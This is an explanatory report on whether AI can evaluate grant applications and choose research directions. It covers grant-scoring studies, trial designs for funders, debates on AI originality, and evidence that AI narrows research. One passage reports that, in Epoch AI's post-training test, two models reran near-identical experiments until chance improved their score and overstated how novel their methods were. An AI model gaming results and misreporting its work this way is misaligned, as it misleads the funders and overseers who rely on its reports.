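A model can learn some of this skill from past results, and a small model with the right training can beat a large one without it. The skill didn't carry over well to other subjects. Every model scored below 50% on a second set of recent methods, for tasks such as producing speech or predicting the properties of molecules. In the main test, the training and test examples also came from the same years, so the small model may partly have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time, whereas a funder needs to know which will win later. Even a method that scores highest on a test may address an unimportant question.

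### Scoring grant applications

Judging grant applications is the closest of these tests to a funder's real work, and reviewers often disagree about them. Thelwall and colleagues cite an analysis by Jerrim and De Vries of about 4,000 social science proposals, in which the correlation between reviewers was only 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers comparing the same two applications would prefer the same one about 56% of the time.

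In their own study of 2,267 British applications, Thelwall and colleagues compared six models with the outside reviewers who read individual applications and members of the panels that made the final choice. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, performed best of the six after the researchers averaged ten attempts at each application.

| Average correlation | With one outside reviewer | With one panel member |
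|---|---|---|
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model nearly matched an outside reviewer but was far behind a panel member. Panel members read the outside reviews before scoring, which may be one reason they agreed more. The model also had only two sections of each application and no information about the team's ability or the budget.

Disagreement among reviewers limits how well any judge can do on this kind of test. Suppose each reviewer's score is the application's real merit plus that reviewer's own random error. If reviewers correlate at 0.24 with each other, an AI that knew the real merit perfectly would correlate at only about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with a single reviewer. A superintelligent judge of grants could therefore look fairly mediocre. The model's 0.19 and a human reviewer's 0.24 are both well below that limit.

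Sandström and Thelwall (2026) found similar results in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, which tested models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best correlation with the experts' judgments was 0.33, about half the correlation between reviewers. The model achieved this when it read only the title and summary, and its correlation fell to 0.24 when it read the full text.

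In 1997 Wennerås and Wold showed that women applying for these same fellowships had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. An AI that matched the 1994 reviewers perfectly would have reproduced their bias against women and still received full marks on the test.

An AI can screen applications badly, even though screening out weak ones before expert review, as the La Caixa foundation does, looks easier than picking winners. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a language model and a simple list of keywords could decide which of 959 proposals to an Indian national programme fitted the programme's priorities. A committee had selected 323 of the proposals for the next stage. The language model would have rejected 175 of those, more than half, and the keyword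 list 68.

That seems to contradict the finding that AI rarely rejects proposals. The difference is probably because Nagarajappa and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question and gave it strict rules for excluding proposals. How readily an AI rejects proposals depends a good deal on its instructions, so a funder has to test the exact system it plans to use and should pay particular attention to good proposals that the system rejects.

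### Whether a stronger AI would do better

Many of these studies tested models that were far from the best available. Most of the models Zhong and colleagues tested were small or light versions. Both studies that scored whole grant applications used medium-sized models that run on a funder's own computers, because applications are confidential. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026, and even weaker evidence about superintelligence.

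Overall ability doesn't seem to guarantee research taste. Larger models clearly did better in Kanke's test, but leading models barely beat chance at choosing between AI safety proposals. The quick gains from training suggest that taste may lag partly because developers have had few good examples to train on, and Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. It would be a mistake to plan as if AI will always be poor at picking research directions.

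It is harder to recognise an AI that picks research directions better than experts do. Such an AI would sometimes disagree with experts because it was right, and it would lose marks each time on a test that scores agreement. A bad AI would lose marks for disagreeing too, so we couldn't distinguish the two from the score alone. Agreement with experts is useful for finding out whether an AI has reroughly reached human level, but only the results of the research it picks can show whether it chooses better than they do.

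Most of the tests also concern research on AI itself, where experiments are quick and results are public, so they are a poor guide to how an AI would choose between a vaccine platform and battery storage. A fund that wants to know how an AI would make such choices will have to run its own trial.

### A trial for a funder

The cheapest way to start is to test the AI on past decisions. A fund could give it applications from 2018, for example, and see whether it ranks the projects that later succeeded above those that failed. But the AI's training data may include the outcomes. Any model trained on recent text has been exposed to the success of messenger RNA vaccines, and telling it to assume that the year is 2018 won't erase that information. Sandström and Thelwall reminded their models several times that the applications dated from 1994, so that the models wouldn't mark them down as out of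 date, but this could not remove what the models had learned about medicine since then.

The fund could keep later knowledge out by using a model whose training data ended before the results came in, or by testing on decisions so recent that the model cannot know the results. But a model from several years ago is much weaker than the one the fund would use, and recent projects have produced few results. The fund should also remove names, because a model might recognise a scientist who later won a prize. The fund can compare only projects that somebody paid for, though these will include some that it rejected. A test like this can rule out a bad AI at little cost, but it can't show that an AI is good enough to put in charge.

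Next, the fund could run the AI alongside its panel for a year or two. The AI would rank every new application, and the fund would hide the ranking until the panel had decided, so that neither influenced the other. Staff could then examine where the two differed and whether the AI would have rejected any applications. They could also check whether the ranking changes when they reorder the applications or swap a woman's name for a man's.

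During this period the AI should also forecast things that people can check fairly soon, such as whether a team will recruit its volunteers by March or whether a battery will survive 1,000 charges. Scoring these forecasts as Kanke did would show whether events the AI gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Applicants should know how the fund will use the AI in real decisions. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for the AI instead of for experts, and an AI that otherwise judges well may judge badly when applicants are trying to please it.

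Neither stage shows whether the AI's choices lead to better research. To test that, the fund has to randomly assign each grant decision to the AI or the panel, then compare how the two groups of projects turn out. Before it starts, it should define success in writing, for example as a treatment that reaches patients or a method that other laboratories adopt, and appoint outside judges who don't know who picked which project. The definition matters because it can change the result. In Kanke's study, four sets of experiments tested the same idea and all supported it, but one was counted as a failure because the AI had set its threshold at 8 percentage points instead of 5.

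Suppose that 10% of the panel's projects succeed and that the AI could raise this to 15%. That would be a very large improvement, half as many successes again for the same money. But most projects would fail in both groups, so chance could easily hide the difference or create a false one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of grants needed in each group is then approximately

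(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² = 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 683.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the fund hopes to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the fund should plan for about 690 grants in each group, or 1,380 in total.

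A fund that spends $100 million a year and gives each project $500,000 makes 200 grants a year. The table shows how long it would take to award enough of them.

| Success rate, panel and AI | Grants in each group | Years to award them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | about 3,840 | 38 |
| 10% and 15% | about 690 | 7 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 2 |

If projects take five years to show results, the fund would need about 12 years to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. It could not realistically detect a rise to 12% on its own, but several funders running the trial together might.

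The fund could shorten the test by comparing only the projects on which the AI and the panel disagree, since the projects they both choose can't show which of them chooses better. Suppose each lists 200 projects a year and 100 appear on both lists. The fund could pay for those 100, then draw lots to choose 50 of the projects that only the panel wanted and 50 that only the AI wanted. If the shared projects and the panel's own both succeed 10% of the time, and the AI's full list succeeds 15% of the time, then the projects only the AI wanted succeed 20% of the time. To detect that difference, the fund would need about 200 projects from each group, which would take four years instead of seven.

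Even so, the answer would come nine years after the trial began, and by then the fund would have replaced the AI many times. A good result for a model from 2027 would be only indirect evidence about a model from 2036. The fund could look at early signs of success instead, but the AI might be better at finding projects that show those signs than projects that do well in the end. The fund could also keep drawing lots permanently for a small share of its grants, so that each new model is compared with the panel in the same way and the evidence builds up.

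## Whether a system trained on the past can imagine new technologies

An AI that chose well among the applications a fund receives might still never think of a technology that nobody had applied to develop. Some critics argue that it never could, because a language model learns from what people have already written, while new technologies come from people who imagine something the past gives no reason to expect. If they are right, an AI in charge of research would keep improving familiar technologies and reject the strangest ideas, including a few of the most important. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 contradict part of this argument, but not all of it.

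### Learning from the record

*Theory Is All You Need* (2024), by the management scholars Felin and Holweg, makes the argument in detail. It responds to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had advised replacing human decision-makers with algorithms "whenever possible".

Felin and Holweg compare how language models and children learn. By early 2024, the latest models had been trained on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person would need more than 164,000 years to read. From this text a model learns which words tend to go together, and it writes by predicting the next one. A child hears only about 36.5 million words by age five, yet goes on to say things that nobody has said before. Felin and Holweg conclude that people not only absorb patterns but also form theories of how things work, which reach beyond the data.

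Felin and Holweg argue that because a language model learns from frequency, its output reflects whatever most texts support. They imagine a model in 1633, trained on everything published by then, being asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nearly every astronomy book put the Earth at the centre, and that theory predicted the planets' movements well, so the model's output would describe Galileo as deluded. It would be more likely to support astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

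The rest of the argument applies to any careful reasoner. A rational person is supposed to hold each belief only as strongly as the evidence supports it, which Felin and Holweg call "data-belief symmetry". They think discovery often needs asymmetry, where an inventor believes in an idea that current data seem to refute, figures out what would have to be true for it to work, and runs experiments that produce the missing data.

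### Powered flight

Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and that the largest ones struggle to take off. He concluded that a machine heavy enough to carry a person could not fly. Lord Kelvin, one of the greatest physicists of the time, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed. Early attempts at flight seemed to confirm their view. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot, died in a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's powered aircraft failed in front of a crowd in October 1903. The New York Times estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew that December.

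The Wrights knew about the earlier failures, but Wilbur wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". In Felin and Holweg's account, the brothers succeeded because they had a theory of what causes flight and used it to decide what to observe. They divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at birds' weight, but the Wrights studied how birds hold their wings in a turn and built wings that the pilot could twist.

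Their work on lift shows how a theory leads to new data. Engineers of the time calculated lift, in pounds, as

k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient,

with the area in square feet and the speed in miles per hour. The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k was a constant that many engineers took to be 0.005. By that figure, a wing of 500 square feet with a coefficient of 0.5 would lift 1,125 pounds at 30 miles per hour. When the Wrights' 1901 glider lifted far less than they had calculated, they looked for the error, built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, and settled on a value for k of about 0.0033. The same wing would then lift only about 740 pounds, roughly what their 1903 aircraft weighed with its pilot.

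A language model trained on the engineering books of 1901 would probably have repeated 0.005, so the example is good evidence that reading alone isn't enough. But the Wrights also needed experiments to find the right figure, and an AI can run those too. King's robot Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models proposed ways to train other models, an automated system tested them, and the results guided the next proposals. This search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. Part of what Felin and Holweg describe as a difference between machines and people is a difference between reading and experimenting.

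Felin and Holweg also admit that they picked a stubborn belief that happened to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which stubborn beliefs will turn out that way. People who thought they had built perpetual motion machines were just as stubborn. A funder therefore can't simply back everyone who defies the evidence.

The example also compares AI with inventors, but an AI that steered technology would replace the people who fund them. Kelvin and Newcomb had human imaginations and still dismissed flight. The American War Department gave Langley $50,000, while the Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money. An AI doing the War Department's job would only have had to recognise a good theory of flight when two bicycle makers explained it. That should be easier than inventing the aeroplane, though an AI that judged proposals by how well they matched expert opinion would probably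 have funded either Langley or no one.

### When people act on the forecast

Helga Nowotny, a sociologist of science and former president of the European Research Council, is more concerned with what people do with an AI's forecasts than with what the AI can imagine. Her book *In AI We Trust* (2021) argues that people turn to predictive algorithms to gain control over the future but can end up with less of it, because they begin to act as the algorithms predict and to see a future that is still open as settled.

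A research fund could easily neglect an equally promising field by relying on an AI trained on past results. Suppose projects in two fields each have a 10% chance of success, but the AI forecasts 10% for one field and 2% for the other, which has a short and discouraging record. The fund gives all 200 of its grants to the first field and gets about 20 successes. The second field gets no money and produces nothing. The next AI, trained on the updated record, has even less reason to recommend the second field, and the fund's own results would not reveal the mistake.

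Nowotny's argument would apply even to a highly imaginative AI, so no discovery by an AI could refute it. It also applies to people. Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he did not have "the slightest molecule of faith" in flying machines, and a forecast from someone so respected can discourage others. An AI that many funders consulted would influence more people than any one scientist.

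The danger depends on how a funder uses the forecasts. If the fund gave 5% of its grants, ten a year, to the field where the AI predicted a 2% success rate, then over five years it would expect one success if the AI was right and five successes if the AI was wrong. It would learn of a large mistake fairly quickly.

### New ideas in mathematics

Later results in mathematics are strong evidence against Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model "cannot go beyond the realms covered by the inputs". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

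Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some of these puzzles 99% of the rules can hold at once, and in others barely 1% can. The conjecture is that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard when the unknowns can take enough values. Nearly all computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. Attempts to prove such results rely on codes, which are ways of writing down a solution with so much repetition that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places.

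Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on the night of the release. Aaronson (2026) quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She added that it was neither the long code nor the short code. She found the paper almost impossible to read without an AI's help and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. But she knew the standard tools well and did not recognise this one, which is good evidence that the AI had invented it.

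People were inventing codes for the same family of problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own result when they heard rumours of the AI's. One of them, Dor Minzer of MIT, had worked on related problems for seven years. According to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, his two students had built a new code, which the team used to prove a weaker statement related to the conjecture. The AI therefore showed the same kind of originality as leading researchers and reached a stronger result.

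Another of OpenAI's results answers the thought experiment about 1633 more directly. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation if it could consult the right reference table. Aaronson writes that most experts expected the answer to be no, but the AI proved that it is yes. A model that could only repeat the majority opinion would have got this wrong.

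In 2026, someone working with Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerned polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the formulas. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao remarked in July 2026 that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search, so the AI probably did not find it by blind trial and error.

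Felin and Holweg partly allowed for these results. They were describing the models of 2024, and they conceded in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the reasoning they thought unique to people. Models now also learn from their own successful attempts at problems, so they acquire some knowledge that no earlier text contained, and "trained on the past" describes them less accurately than it once did.

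### Solving, inventing and asking

Originality covers several abilities, and an AI may have one without the others. One is solving a problem that someone else has posed, such as finding which of twenty wings produces the most lift. Another is inventing a method, as the Wrights did when they steered by twisting the wings. A third is posing a new question or seeing that an old one is the wrong question. The Wrights asked how a pilot could stay in control, whereas LeConte had asked how heavy a flying animal can be.

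AI can clearly solve mathematical problems that are posed to it. It has also invented mathematical methods, since the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needed a new code. Aaronson also lists a faster way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) that takes a completely different approach from the previous record-holding methods.

Outside mathematics, AI has a more mixed record of inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for post-training, the training that follows a model's first learning from text. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

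On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both made their methods sound newer than they were. A funder who relied on such write-ups would have greatly overestimated how inventive the models were.

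The low scores must partly reflect difficulty in carrying out an idea, as well as in imagining one. Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data still failed to match its result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. The comparison is also demanding because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Most human teams with the same computing time would probably not have invented anything as good.

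Other tests show AI getting better at this kind of work. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them design the experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. Both tests gave the AI a clear goal and a number to improve.

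### Who posed the question

The mathematical results provide almost no evidence about whether AI can pose good questions, because people posed the famous ones. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Choosing those problems drew on generations of human judgement about what is worth knowing. Proposing Khot's conjecture was an achievement in its own right. The conjecture was useful long before anyone proved it, because it suggested a single reason why many different problems are hard to solve even approximately.

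Felin and Holweg rank formulating a problem above solving one. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, call the two "categorically different", because choosing a problem means weighing its importance against what is practical and what others need. They give the example of searching for solid materials to replace the liquid inside batteries. An AI can generate candidates that conduct well, are stable, or can be made cheaply, but a person still has to decide which missing property is holding the technology back. King, who is far more optimistic about AI scientists, agrees that people are still better at identifying important questions rather than merely tractable ones.

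New questions often start with a result that doesn't fit existing theory. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. His colleagues were hostile for years, but he had discovered a new form of matter, quasicrystals, and later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have dismissed the observation because it contradicted the training data. They also cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models extended known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. Shechtman's colleagues failed in much the same way, so AI shares this weakness with most experts, and science has relied on the few who don't have it.

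There is little direct evidence so far on the questions AI comes up with itself, and it is fairly discouraging. Agents that could choose any question within an area settled on familiar public data, and experienced reviewers rated AI research proposals below human papers. But developers have put far more effort into training AI to answer questions than to ask them. Good questions can also go unrecognised for a long time. Researchers took years to appreciate how useful Khot's question was, and an AI could already have proposed one as good without anyone noticing.

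### From mathematics to technology

An AI can be wrong very often in mathematics and still be extremely useful. If OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, it failed on roughly nine out of ten, but each failure used only computing time. If each attempt had instead required a $5 million battery prototype, the 4,000 attempts would have cost $20 billion, or 200 years of spending for a fund with $100 million a year.

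Checking is also much faster in mathematics. Many of the manuscripts came with a version that a computer could verify line by line. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error and, Huxiu reports, repaired 14 others. Bisht and colleagues compare this with battery materials, where a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and only indicates whether a material will be stable. Making the material can take months, and then somebody has to interpret the result. An AI that learns from its mistakes can therefore make millions of them in mathematics in the time a laboratory takes to make one.

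Much of what an engineer knows is also missing from the published record. Laboratories rarely report failed recipes or the small adjustments that make a published recipe work. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on unpublished failed experiments. The model predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. A funder that wants more inventive AI could therefore start by paying laboratories to record their failures.

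AI's success with mathematical proofs is a reasonable guide to how well it will design new programs and chips, because a computer can test those designs in minutes or hours. It is a much poorer guide to vaccines, whose final test takes place in people over several years.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of originality. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, he would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

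Much of what Einstein needed already existed. He had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. The missing idea was that mass curves space and time. Examiners could easily check whether an AI had found it, because general relativity gives the extra turn in each orbit as

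6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds, or 43 over the 415 orbits in a century.

What a pass would prove depends on how much the examiners give away.

| What the examiners ask | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| "Find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" | Invent the theory after people have posed the problem |
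| "Explain Mercury's orbit" | See that a small discrepancy calls for a new theory of gravity |
| "What should physicists work on next?" | Find the question as well as the answer |

The question about Mercury is a good test of Felin and Holweg's argument because past experience was misleading. Astronomers had discovered Neptune by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, and several looked for another unseen planet near the Sun. An AI that relied on precedent would do the same.

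A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and the AI might fail because it had read too little. Footnotes and introductions added later to old books could also reveal the answer. Machines have managed easier versions of the task. King describes BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that rediscovered known scientific laws by searching tables of numbers for constant ratios and products. He still considers it an unsolved problem how a machine could invent concepts that its designers had not supplied. The AI in this test would need to invent such a concept, curved spacetime.

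General relativity is also a theory rather than a technology. A more useful test for a funder might be to train an AI on texts up to 1899, give it a simulated wind tunnel with a limited number of runs, and ask it to design a flying machine. The examiners could then repeat the test without mentioning flight, asking only which neglected technology deserved a thousand dollars.

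## Keeping research varied and willing to take risks

An AI that could imagine new technologies might still send too many researchers after the same ones. Every funder has to divide its money between exploitation (using the best option already known) and exploration (trying options of unknown value). Funders that explore too little miss better options, but exploring too much wastes money on ideas that fail. The balance is harder to strike when many people choose separately, because choices that make sense for each person can be bad for the group.

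### Ten teams and one safe project

Suppose ten research teams share their results, so everyone can use the best result any team finds. They know one project will yield 15. Many other projects are untried, and each has a 10% chance of yielding 100 and a 90% chance of yielding nothing. An untried project is therefore worth only 10 on average, and a team that cares only about its own results will choose the known one.

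| What the ten teams do | Expected best result |
|---|---|
| All work on the known project | 15 |
| All try the same unknown project | 10 |
| All try different unknown projects | 65 |
| Nine try different unknown projects and one works on the known project | 67 |

If all ten teams try different unknown projects, the chance that every one fails is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the expected best result is 65. Moving one team to the known project lowers the chance of a big success to 61% but guarantees the group at least 15, so the expected best result rises to 67. Moving a second team there would duplicate the first team's work and lower the expected best result to 63.

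A planner who sees all ten teams can get 67 instead of 15 by judging the projects as a set, without knowing anything the teams don't. Many funders score applications one at a time and fund the top scorers. An AI that did the same would keep choosing safe projects, however accurate its scores were. A superintelligence should be very good at calculating which set of projects is best, which is a point in favour of letting it see the whole budget. But if it sent every team to the one unknown project it rated highest, the expected best result would be 10, lower than if nobody had explored.

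### How information can narrow a search

Telling people more about the options can make them explore less. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues studied this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), using a mathematical model, an experiment and the history of genetics. The name comes from a story about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see better, instead of where he dropped them.

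In one version of their model, five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of yielding 0, a 10% chance of yielding 6 and a 20% chance of yielding 15. The researchers choose twice and see everyone's first results before choosing again. If they know nothing at the start, they spread out over the five projects and then all move to the best one. Each researcher gets an average of 3.6 in the first round and 11.0 in the second, or 14.6 in total.

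Now suppose they learn at the start that one particular project yields 6. A researcher who tries an unknown project instead gives up 2.4 on average in the first round, for a 20% chance of finding a project that yields 9 more in the second, which is worth 1.8. Because the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, all five choose the known project in both rounds and get 12 each. They end up worse off because they received true and relevant information. If one of them had explored, the chance of a discovery would have been worth 1.8 on average to each of the five, or 9 altogether, but the explorer alone would have had to bear the average loss of 2.4.

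Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested 180 people in a game with the same structure. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains, where a diamond was worth most, a ruby less and a topaz least. In some rounds the players could see one gem before they started. Seeing a ruby cut the group's earnings by 5% and made the group 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference, and seeing a diamond helped a great deal.

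Something similar seems to have happened in medicine. Tangier disease leaves people with very little HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates. They did not find the gene that causes the disease, ABCA1, until 1999. Early research on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, turned up only weak leads, and scientists searched more widely. They found the responsible gene in 1991, eight years before ABCA1, although the two diseases had received a similar number of papers.

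Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. Finding such a gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. These diseases might simply be harder, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also used differences between diseases that arose by chance. Scientists tend to start with genes that people share with mice, because mouse experiments are cheaper, and those genes happen to be more promising for some diseases than for others. The result held up, which is fairly strong evidence that the early finds themselves narrowed the search.

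A good AI adviser could make research narrower. If a thousand funders all receive the same accurate forecast that one type of battery is fairly good, each has a reason to back it and leave the riskier types to somebody else. An AI that controlled the whole budget could fund the exploration that no single funder wants to pay for. On this point, unusually, an AI that only advises may do more harm than one with real authority.

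Competition is another remedy. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby no longer reduced the group's earnings, though players still explored less. When only one player could profit, the streetlight effect disappeared.

### What has happened where people use AI

Venture capitalists have used software for years to choose which young companies to invest in. In *Data-driven Investors*, Maxime Bonelli found that firms that adopted such tools moved towards startups whose businesses resembled earlier ones. They became better at avoiding failures among these startups but less likely to pick the rare major successes.

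In an interview for HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli says he measured familiarity by comparing each startup's business description with those of startups that investors had already funded in the same industry. To check that the software was causing the change, he used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made web companies much cheaper to start. Investors in some industries suddenly had more candidates to screen, and so a stronger reason to automate.

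Whether this change is bad for investors depends on the size of the successes they miss. Ten safe companies that each return twice the investment do better than nine failures and one company that returns fifteen times the investment, but worse than nine failures and one that returns fifty times. Society may lose more than investors do, because other people also benefit from a new technology. The tools in Bonelli's study learned from the records of past startups, so his findings may not apply to an AI that can reason about a company unlike any before it.

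Data tools have also widened some investors' choices. ECGI's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* describes investors who used data to find startups outside their usual networks. After such an investor entered a region with little venture capital, activity there rose by roughly 10 to 30%. A tool can therefore lead investors to new places while making them more cautious about new kinds of business.

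In the largest study of AI use in science, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers. They found, as Bisht and colleagues report, that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists collectively studied and 22% less engagement between scientists.

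Ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference in output doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's productivity. The fall in topics is also small, and a supporter could reasonably accept it in return for much faster progress on the rest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which topics disappeared. Bisht and colleagues think they are the hard ones with little data.

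Other evidence, however, links AI to more creative research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, in a sample of more than a million. It scored creativity by combining how new a paper was with how often others cited it. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining old ideas in new ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were better at introducing new concepts.

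Both findings can be true, because a thousand chemists could each use AI to write a more original paper and still all write about the same few materials. AI can also draw people to neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structure was already available. AlphaFold2 provided new information about the neglected proteins, which removed one reason for scientists to avoid them. Funders could look for other subjects that people avoid because data is missing.

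### The range of AI's own ideas

These studies are mostly about people who use AI. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examines how varied research would be if AI produced the ideas. Tang and Yang gave AI agents sets of five related papers from 155 research areas, ranging from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power, and collected 219,655 ideas. They tested five agent designs with five language models, and always told the agents to propose something new.

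Tang and Yang used a program that places texts with similar meanings close together, then measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, with an average distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599. They were less spread out in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics.

The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same work. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas contained a research question that was not in the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. An AI in charge of a research programme might therefore produce many new methods for answering existing questions.

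Some of the difference may come from the test, because an idea based on five related papers will probably be closer to the middle of its field than any one of those papers. Four of the five models were also small ones that anyone can download. But the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range (0.518, against 0.585 for comparable human papers), so better models may not fix the problem by themselves.

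### Grant applications and the pull of success

AI is already affecting which projects governments fund, although the funding agencies aren't using it to choose them. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied applications to the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had confidential applications, both successful and unsuccessful, from two large universities, as well as the public summaries of every award. They used word choice to estimate how much of each summary a language model had written or revised.

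Awards with heavy use of a language model ranked 4 to 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those with light use, and more closely resembled work the same agency had funded the year before. Heavy use was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but made no clear difference at the National Science Foundation. NIH projects with heavy use produced about 5% more papers, but those papers were not clearly more highly cited.

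Qian and colleagues compared each scientist's applications with one another, so the results don't simply reflect differences between people. They also had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, and the distinctiveness scores hardly changed, which suggests that the ideas had become more alike, not only the wording. Still, these are correlations. A scientist might use AI mainly for routine applications and write the unusual ones alone.

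If AI does make applications more conventional, an agency that trained its own AI on successful applications could reinforce the trend. Applicants would use AI to imitate past winners, and the agency's AI would favor those applications.

People can narrow a field without help from AI, however. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The concentration of attention across topics changed little until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years, on a scale where 0 means that every topic gets equal attention and 1 means that a single topic gets it all. More than half of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI.

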